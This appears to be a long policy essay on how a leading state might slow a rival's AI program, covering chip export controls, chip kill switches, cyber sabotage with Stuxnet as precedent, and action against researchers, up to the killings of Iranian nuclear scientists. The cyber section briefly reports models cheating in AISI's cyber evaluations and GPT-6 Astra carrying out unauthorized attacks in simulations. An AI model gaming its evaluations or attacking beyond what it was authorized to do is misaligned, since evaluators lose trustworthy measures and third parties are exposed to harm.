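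The US government has repeatedly changed its restrictions on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules, but in July it agreed to allow them again. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 to selected Chinese customers. Officials had apparently concluded that a complete ban was pushing China to build its own chips faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The rules of January 2026 capped shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and they required independent testing and a 25% tariff. The government continued to bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

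Beijing then restricted imports of the H200. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so this stockpile would have increased China's compute at the end of 2025 by almost a third. That is nearly as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by then.

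China wants to depend less on American technology, so it accepted a delay that Washington was no longer trying to impose. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

Chinese companies have also got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served TikTok's owner ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

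On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to limit remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers will need a license to send these chips to any data center worldwide that gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a tiny amount for frontier training. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

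The rule takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register, which was expected on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Its legal basis may be open to challenge. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service did not fall under its export rules.

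Early reactions suggest the rule matters. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* (The Indian Express). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, though Nvidia expects other buyers to make up the difference. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures.

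It is much less clear how much time the controls have bought. CNAS (2025) predicted that the capability gap between the two countries would widen as the controls took hold. The gap still averages about seven months, and nobody can observe how large it would be without the controls.

If compute doubles every nine months, the sevenfold American advantage in installed compute equals about 25 months of growth, yet China is only about seven months behind in capability. The compute gap is not entirely due to export controls, since the United States also spends more on data centers. But the comparison suggests that delaying a rival's chip supply by a month sets back its capability by much less than a month, as long as the rival can use its chips efficiently and learn from the leader's models.

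Smuggling weakens the controls further. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. This supports earlier claims by American officials about the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The patterns do not show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

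Chinese chips are still far from replacing Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as slower than Nvidia's chips but increasingly good enough for practical use. The main limit is how many Huawei can make. But Beijing has more reason to pay for domestic chips each time Washington changes the terms of sale, and a later American cutoff cannot affect the chips China makes itself.

### Chips that report their location or switch off

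Some proposals would make controls easier to enforce by building them into the chips. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes *compute security*, in which states track advanced chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using features such as geolocation. The stated aim is to keep the chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but the same features would help the United States catch smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

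One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a coded question that only that chip can answer, then measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the reply is slow, the chip may be far away or the network may be congested, so an inspector needs a server near Malaysia to confirm that a chip sold there is still there. If the chip stops answering, the inspector knows that something is wrong but can't tell where the chip has gone.

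Chips that can be disabled remotely would give the chipmaker's government much more power. Such chips might need a new digital permit every few weeks to keep running. The government could then shut down a rival's imported chips within weeks, without violence, by withholding the permits. Nvidia has publicly opposed such kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them. An attacker who learned to trigger the shutdown could disable the leader's own data centers if they used the same chips.

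The switch would work only on chips that had it when the rival acquired them, so it would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already delivered. A government that fears a cutoff would also have good reason to refuse chips that have it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Beijing has since held back most H200s, even though they had no known switch. Remote controls would be more practical in third countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where data center owners want American chips and already have to satisfy American licensing rules to get them.

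## Could cyberattacks stop a program without open war?

A government unwilling to bomb a nuclear-armed rival might still hack it. Hendrycks and colleagues put covert sabotage low on their escalation ladder, above espionage and below open cyberattacks and missile strikes. They think covert sabotage could severely disrupt a rival's project "with minimal diplomatic fallout".

A cyberattacker can do a little damage or a lot, stop at any point and deny involvement. The victim may not even realize it was attacked, because training runs often go wrong on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of a run are hard to predict even without faults. In 2024 Meta reported that a training run for its Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. Failures this frequent would make sabotage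 much easier to hide. But engineers who deal with constant failures are also good at recovering from them, and Meta kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

Secrecy limits what sabotage can achieve, because a rival that doesn't know about an attack has no reason to change its plans. A rival may also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

### Stuxnet

The main precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that process uranium into reactor fuel or, at higher levels of enrichment, material for bombs. Stuxnet made centrifuges fail while their operators saw normal readings, so the failures looked like bad engineering.

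The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm together, in a program that began in 2006, and had tested it on replica centrifuges. Neither government has officially admitted this. The main damage came in late 2009 or early 2010, after more than three years of preparation.

The damage estimate is inferred. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) noted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers. The timing also fits a late 2010 statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy agency, that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier (quoted in Design World). Natanz had about 9,000 centrifuges deployed, according to Dawn, so the attack probably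 destroyed about one in nine.

A security company in Belarus discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz, and researchers around the world analyzed it and published how it worked. That November, international inspectors reported that Iran had briefly halted enrichment at the plant. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) raised Stuxnet as a possible cause in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* but could not confirm it.

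Iran recovered quickly by some measures. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), the Washington group where Albright works, tracked how much enriched uranium the plant produced from each unit of uranium fed into it. This ratio rose after the attack, and by autumn 2011 it was back to about its level in summer 2009, just before the worm is thought to have arrived.

People still disagree about how much time the attack gained. American officials told the New York Times that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. According to the Iran Times, the Institute's experts concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the expansion of Natanz but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the attack was neither very effective nor well timed, and that it may have helped Iran on balance.

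Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure Stuxnet's effect on Iran's centrifuges or on its uranium stockpile. The Institute estimated that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had deployed 9,000 and lost another 1,000 to routine breakage, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing 1,000 to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. The attack may therefore have limited how far the plant could grow, even though the uranium kept piling up. For a leader trying to slow a rival's AI program, the stockpile is the better comparison because the goal is to delay the finished product.

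### How a training run differs from a centrifuge hall

Developers can usually restore a damaged model, whereas they would have to replace a broken centrifuge. During training, they regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*. If sabotage stops a run, the engineers fix the fault, reload the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. If the sabotage stays hidden for a month, they lose that month's work and the time it takes to find the cause, provided they kept a checkpoint from before the sabotage began.

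Hidden damage could therefore set a program back much more than an obvious failure. But engineers test the model as it trains and compare its progress with forecasts from smaller runs. These checks are likely to reveal any damage bad enough to ruin the model, and if the damage is too slight for them to detect, the rival may still end up with a model that is nearly as good. Hidden damage would also be a strange choice for a leader that fears a careless rival, because it might make the rival's AI harder to control.

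A cyberattack that ruins a training run still leaves most of the program intact. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone would prevent a state from developing advanced AI, since it could move training to other facilities. A commenter writing as one of MAIM's authors replied that the most worrying stage, in which thousands of AIs do AI research on their own, would probably last for months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

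Cyberattacks would have to disrupt the program repeatedly. In the earlier example, the rival has six months of work left and the leader needs to delay it by 12 months. The remaining work must then take 18 months, so attacks would have to keep the program idle for two-thirds of that time. If the rival needs ten days to recover from each attack, the leader must succeed every 15 days, or about 36 times. If each attack instead ruins a three-month training run and takes another month to investigate, three successes in a row would be enough, provided the rival has no second run under way elsewhere.

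A leader trying to stop a rival just short of superintelligence would also have a deadline. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stuxnet did not have to destroy particular centrifuges on a particular day. The paper cites the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who found that attackers who gain one of speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation tend to lose some of the other two. It also finds that cyberattacks have made a difference in war only when the attacker was much stronger than its target. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's communications and power in 2022 were limited, and Ukraine recovered quickly. China is far closer to the United States in strength than Iran was in 2009.

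### Does a lead in AI bring a lead in hacking?

Stuxnet took years of expert work. If AI could do that work in days, a leader might be able to keep attacking faster than its rival could recover.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial equipment.

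AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to gain administrative control of the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

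| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
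| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the Zero Energy run counts, and TechInformed reports the Kimi K3 result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A government could afford thousands of attempts at those prices.

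OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Outside test results are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on current commercial software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%, but Irregular recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

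The leader seems to have an edge over its followers. The Decoder reports that in the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, leading American models took full control of their targets in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, never did. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also shows that models can go from constant failure to constant success in one generation. For a few months, a leader might be able to break into networks that its follower's AI couldn't.

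### What the tests leave out

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which is reasonable for judging what a government could do with its own country's models. Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no human security team, some standard defenses were off, and security updates were missing. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

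AISI still regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets or human guidance might improve them. But AISI reported in July finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score does not always reflect hacking skill.

The ranges' biggest limitation is that they only test whether a model can gain control of a network, which is the first step in sabotage. They don't show whether the model could stay hidden for weeks, do lasting damage to an AI program or find a new way in after the defenders closed the old one. They also don't measure how long the victim would take to recover, which largely determines how long an attack would delay the program.

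The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary hackers lack, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This would help a leader against a careless target. It is weaker evidence of what would work against a laboratory that expects a foreign government to attack it.

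### How the advantage wears off

Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws, and they may not need the best models. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to help fight them off, though this took considerable effort and the attackers had already broken in. A follower that expects sabotage could use its own models to search its networks for flaws before the leader does. Stricter security would make its laboratories even harder to enter.

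A cyber weapon may also work only once. When defenders discover an attack, they can close the way in, study the attacker's tools and reuse them. Bahrami and colleagues therefore think cyber weapons are better used than threatened, since a government that reveals one to deter a rival also helps the rival block it. Saving the weapon for a crisis is risky too, because the target's systems keep changing. In 2017 a Pentagon advisory board warned that nobody could be confident that stored cyber weapons would work when needed.

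Bahrami and colleagues think AI could overcome these limits. They think the outcome depends on whether an attacker can strike faster than the defender can recover. If AI keeps finding new ways in before the defender has repaired the last damage, temporary disruptions could have a permanent effect. The 36 successful attacks in the earlier example would then be less far-fetched. But their argument is mostly conceptual, and the two lead authors work for companies that sell AI security. AI should also speed up repairs, and no published test has shown which side gains more.

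Any advantage the leader has in hacking may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The low end comes from GLM-5.2, which matched a model released four months earlier, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports this finding. If the same lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, anyone could download a similarly capable model between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. But a leader that needs to disrupt its rival for 18 months would probably still be doing so long after the rival had similar tools for defending itself and striking back.

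The leader would also have to control its own AI. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An AI that attacked the wrong company or spread through shared software could expose a secret operation, much as Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz led to its discovery.

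## Would acting against a rival's researchers slow its program?

A program's researchers can repair the damage from a cyberattack and start again, so a leader might target the researchers themselves. It could lawfully hire them, refuse them visas or limit joint research. It could also coerce them with travel bans, threats or detention, or kill them, as Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists. In AI, governments have so far relied on visa rules and travel bans. No public evidence suggests that any government has killed a researcher to slow a rival's AI program.

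### Hiring and visas

When a leader hires a rival's researcher, it slows the rival and speeds up its own work. The United States has gained from this for decades, mostly without meaning to weaken anyone. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent. Later figures from their employer, the Carnegie Endowment, reported in HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, show that the United States gained a net 2,145 top AI researchers in 2025 and China lost 1,729.

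However, China keeps more of its graduates than it used to. The share of AI researchers with a first degree from a Chinese university who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Carnegie suggests this is because China's AI industry offers more jobs and the United States has made visas harder to get, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering.

According to EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, the US government also raised the fee for an H-1B visa from a few thousand dollars to $100,000 in September 2025. Employers use these visas to bring in skilled foreigners. Fortune (2026) cites a Stanford finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and fell steeply in the latest year, though more still arrive than leave. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from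 US* (2026) describes thousands of Chinese researchers in all fields returning home, partly because of American hostility and partly because of China's larger research budgets.

Limits on visas and joint research have a security rationale, since visitors can take home what they learn. But a researcher who can't get a visa usually stays where the rival's laboratories can hire them. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions on academic exchange may weaken American research more than they harm China. A leader can also lose talent when researchers go home. Zhilin Yang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* In the earlier formula, where an attack changes the lead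 to *g + d − c*, hiring a rival's researcher raises *d* and lowers *c*, while turning one away may lower *d* and raise *c*.

Even generous offers to relocate would leave most of a rival's staff in place. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its best engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, according to a Reuters report that HK01 cites. Many senior engineers instead moved to Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families.

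### Travel bans and detention

China has made its researchers harder to poach by restricting their travel. On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes this as a warning from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, with no formal ban.

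By May 2026 some top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for the importance of their work as well as their seniority. Earlier that year, while reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, the authorities barred two Manus founders from leaving China. National rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on citizens who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

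These restrictions protect China's program from foreign recruiters but may also slow it. The Straits Times notes that they could make it harder for Chinese companies to attract and keep staff, and ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, presumably before anyone puts them on a list. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done a "very good job" of bringing talent home, but that these might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese researcher in California who expects to lose the freedom to travel after returning has a good reason to stay there.

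The leading country could detain a rival's researchers when they visit. It would probably catch only a few before the visits stopped, and it would lose a chance to recruit the others and learn what they were working on. It would also put its own citizens at risk of retaliation. The State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026) of 19 October already warns Americans about exit bans and wrongful detention in China.

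### The killings in Iran

Most of the recent evidence about killing scientists comes from Iran. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers using bombs and guns killed four people linked to its nuclear program and wounded another, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's work on nuclear weapons. Most accounts blame Israel, which has neither confirmed nor denied a role in these five deaths, according to press reports quoted by the blog Law in Action.

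In June 2025 Israel killed many more scientists and openly took responsibility. On the first night of its 12-day war with Iran, it struck nine of them in their homes at almost the same time. Abbasi-Davani died in these attacks. Counts of the dead vary because not every victim had a clear link to weapons work. The Israeli army listed 11, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identified 19. The Institute found no evidence that the other eight had worked for Iran's weapons program. One of the eight, an AI expert, may have died only because a bomb hit the building next door.

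The killings continued when Israel and the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026. Salem and Shalev (2026) report in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* that Israel appeared to be killing even low-level figures. An Israeli security source told them the aim was to "cut off all the roots", from laboratory workers to the factories that supplied them.

### Did the killings delay Iran?

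Tobey (2012), a former American nuclear security official, concluded after the early killings that such killings could at most delay a weapons program. Such programs involve hundreds of key people, and any country with enough scientists to start one can probably replace several. An attacker also has to predict whose skills the program will need next, and that person may be an engineer or technician rather than a famous physicist. Even the Allied scientists who knew Werner Heisenberg overestimated his part in Germany's wartime atomic work.

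In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Rachel Whitlark and Jenna Jordan reach a similar conclusion from a much larger set of cases. They collected nearly 100 since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They find that removing experts may delay a program but is unlikely to end it, and could make the country want nuclear weapons more. Scientists who are killed can become martyrs, which strengthens public support for the government and its program.

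The defense analyst Dino Garner makes the strongest case that the recent killings worked, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*. Israeli intelligence had concluded that perhaps fewer than 40 people knew how to combine all the parts of a weapon. The scientists on the Israeli army's list were 60 years old on average, and Garner expects Iran to need years to rebuild what they knew. The Institute for Science and International Security also thinks recovery may take far longer than after the earlier killings. Israel destroyed a copy of the program's archive, which would leave new recruits with less to learn from. It also threatened a much larger group of scientists and offered rewards to informants, which would make recruits more afraid.

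Garner assumes the dead scientists left no written record of this knowledge, which is doubtful. According to documents the Institute describes, two of the scientists later killed had urged colleagues in 2003 to write down everything the program had done. Ten of the 11 on the army's list also held university posts, where they could train successors. PBS's *Strike on Iran* reports that Iran had been training younger people for at least a decade. Israeli experts told The Telegraph that every key scientist had at least one deputy, according to Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*.

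Nobody can say how much delay the killings alone caused, because Israel and the United States were bombing Iran's nuclear sites in the same wars. The effect on morale is a little clearer. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli military intelligence official, told The Telegraph that the surviving scientists had seen what happened to their colleagues and still supported the regime. Iran moved most of them into safe houses and hanged one nuclear scientist whom it accused of helping Israel find the others. Living in hiding and suspecting colleagues probably slow research too, though no one has measured by how much.

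The CIA used the fear of assassination to recruit defectors. ProPublica reported that the agency secretly spent millions of dollars staging academic conferences where its officers could approach Iranian scientists. In a New Yorker account quoted in Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, a former officer said the agency had proposed offering scientists the chance to defect, with killing as an option if they refused. Three-quarters of those he approached agreed to cooperate, according to SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran*. Defection removes expertise from the program, as killing does, but a defector can also describe what the program is doing.

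### Do AI programs depend on a few people?

Some employers behave as though individual researchers are hard to replace. Walsh notes that American technology companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which would make little sense if they could easily find someone else. China's travel restrictions also single out individuals. Researchers learn things that never reach a published paper, such as which experiments failed or how to rescue a failing training run. As laboratories publish less, more of this knowledge stays with their staff.

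But AI laboratories often lose important people and carry on. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. By 2023 all eight had left the company, and Google still builds frontier models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and both companies are at the frontier today. These people left gradually, so the examples are weaker evidence of what would happen if a laboratory lost 20 senior researchers in one night. Still, researchers who change companies spread their knowledge to more people, whom an attacker would also have to reach, and published methods and open-weight models help newcomers catch up. An Iranian bomb designer had far fewer colleagues elsewhere who could take over.

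The size of the delay a leader needs is also a problem. In the earlier example, the leader has to slow the rival's research to a third of its normal speed for 18 months. If speed is proportional to the number of researchers, the rival must lose two-thirds of them and replace none during that time. But adding researchers usually brings diminishing returns. If speed rises only with the square root of their number, the rival must lose eight-ninths of them. The share would be smaller if a few people did most of the important work, but the leader would have to know who they were. Israel has killed a few dozen people in a country that Whitlark and Jordan think may have thousands more nuclear scientists.

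AI systems now do part of the research, writing code and running experiments. A laboratory that lost staff could give more of the work to its models, if it had enough compute. People still choose what to work on and judge the results, so losing the best of them would slow the program. But as models take over more of the research, the loss of any one person should matter less. If this continues, an attack on researchers, like one on chip production, would cause the least delay just before superintelligence.

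### Law, retaliation and the lesser evil

The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and laboratory research is at most an indirect part. Tobey adds that nuclear scientists, unlike terrorists, pose no immediate threat of violence and are presumably obeying their own country's laws. Unless their country is at war, he writes, they are not obviously legitimate military targets. AI researchers have an even stronger claim to protection, because most work for companies on a technology with many peaceful uses. Attacks on scientists also kill bystanders, and those in Iran in June 2025 killed many of the scientists' relatives. In CISAC's *Hecker & Milani*, Siegfried Hecker and Abbas Milani called for an end to the killings and pointed out that Iran's own government has also intimidated and imprisoned its scientists.

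A leader would have much to lose if its rival retaliated in kind. The United States has more AI researchers than any other country, and most of them live at ordinary addresses and publish under their own names. Garner, who favors continued pressure on Iran's program, concedes that adversaries will eventually use the precedent against American and Israeli scientists. Many of America's best AI researchers, including the recruits who have helped it most, come from China. If the United States began killing their former classmates, some would surely leave.

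Killing scientists also makes later agreements harder. Inspectors of a nuclear program need to know what each scientist does and to interview them, but Tobey notes that a government can refuse by saying that naming its scientists would endanger them. Inspectors checking limits on AI research might face the same refusal.

Those who defend such killings see them as a lesser evil than war. In Tobey's account, a state that believes a rival's weapon could destroy it may think any delay is worthwhile. An assassination is easier to deny than an air raid and may provoke less retaliation. If the only alternative were a war that killed thousands, killing a few people could seem more humane. A colleague of the former CIA officer similarly defended offering the scientists a chance to defect as "throwing them a lifeline" because they were already in danger.

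In Iran, though, fifteen years of killings did not prevent the wars of 2025 and 2026, and the deadliest attacks on scientists were part of those wars. An attack on Chinese AI researchers would also be hard to deny, since China would immediately suspect the United States. Tobey thought a prudent state would consider assassination only if it had solid evidence of a secret weapons program, faced an existential threat it could not deter, and had no credible chance of a diplomatic solution. The United States and China are still talking about AI, and American companies can still hire many of the researchers such a campaign would kill.

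## What did past attacks on nuclear programs achieve?

Since 1942, states have used commandos, bombers and a computer worm, Stuxnet, to damage each other's nuclear programs. These attacks are the best historical evidence of how much time a state can gain by sabotaging a rival's technology. Historians know most about the Allied campaign against Germany's program in the Second World War, because they can read the records of both sides.

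### Why Germany needed heavy water

Germany began organized atomic research in April 1939. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and set off a chain reaction. In natural uranium, a chain reaction works only if a material called a *moderator* slows the neutrons. A reactor built this way turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

German physicists considered two moderators, graphite and heavy water. They rejected graphite because their samples failed, not realizing that purer graphite would have worked. That left heavy water, which contains a rarer, heavier form of hydrogen. The only large producer was Norsk Hydro, which made it as a by-product of making fertilizer at its hydroelectric plant at Vemork in Norway.

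The first move against this supply killed no one. In early 1940, before Germany invaded Norway, French agents persuaded Norsk Hydro to lend France 185 kilograms of heavy water, the world's entire stock. The plant could then produce ten kilograms a month, so replacing the stock would have taken a year and a half. When France fell, its scientists shipped the heavy water to Britain. But by then Germany held the plant and could make more.

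### The attacks on the Norwegian plant

In November 1942 Britain sent 34 soldiers in two gliders to destroy the Vemork plant. Both gliders crashed, as did one of the bombers towing them. All 34 soldiers and seven airmen died, either in the crashes or by execution after German forces captured them. The Germans also learned from the failed raid what the Allies were targeting, and they added mines, floodlights and guards.

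A Norwegian advance party hid in the mountains through the winter, and six more Norwegians parachuted in to join them. On the night of 27 February 1943, the group got into the plant, destroyed more than 500 kilograms of heavy water and blew up the equipment that made it. Nobody died, and all the saboteurs escaped a search by 3,000 German soldiers. The Germans had repaired the plant by April. British planners then decided that better security had made a second commando raid too difficult.

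The Americans turned to bombing in November 1943, when 143 bombers dropped 711 bombs on the heavy-water plant in Norway, and at least 600 missed. The raid killed about 20 Norwegian civilians. It did extensive damage, but its main effect was to convince the Germans that more raids would follow, so they abandoned heavy-water production in Norway and prepared to move the remaining stock to Germany.

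The stock of heavy water had to cross a lake by ferry. On 20 February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry, the *Hydro*, with a bomb hidden aboard. The cargo contained about 500 kilograms of heavy water, most of it highly diluted. The sinking killed 14 Norwegian passengers and crew and four German soldiers. In all, the attacks killed about 80 people, most of them Allied soldiers or Norwegian civilians.

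### Did the lost heavy water matter?

Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German reactor groups, thought the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany had no working reactor by the end of the war. The last German experiment supports his view. In early 1945, physicists built a small reactor in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in southern Germany, with about 1.5 tons each of uranium and heavy water. It never sustained a chain reaction, and later estimates suggest that it needed about 50 percent more of each material. The commandos and the ferry bombing had together destroyed more than the missing heavy water, which was about 750 kilograms. Without the sabotage, Germany might have had a working reactor before it surrendered.

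But a small reactor would have left Germany far from a bomb. A plutonium bomb would have required ten tons of heavy water or more, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and a weapon design, and Germany was not close to having any of these. Early in the war, an adviser on the Norwegian plant estimated that it would need at least five years at its current capacity to produce a militarily useful amount of heavy water. Most historians conclude that Germany would not have built a bomb in time even if the plant had run at full capacity throughout the war.

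The main reason is that Germany had already decided against a large program. In early 1942 the army concluded that atomic weapons would not affect the outcome of the war, and gave up control of the research. That June, Werner Heisenberg, the program's best-known physicist, told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and asked for only modest funds. Germany spent roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent on its bomb. It had also driven out many of its Jewish physicists and drafted other physicists into the military.

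The first raid on the Norwegian plant took place five months after Germany had chosen a small nuclear program. The Allies did not know about that decision. Their scientists believed that a bomb was possible and respected their German colleagues, so the Allies assumed that Germany was trying as hard as they were. They had found few signs of a large German program, but that could also mean that Germany was hiding it well.

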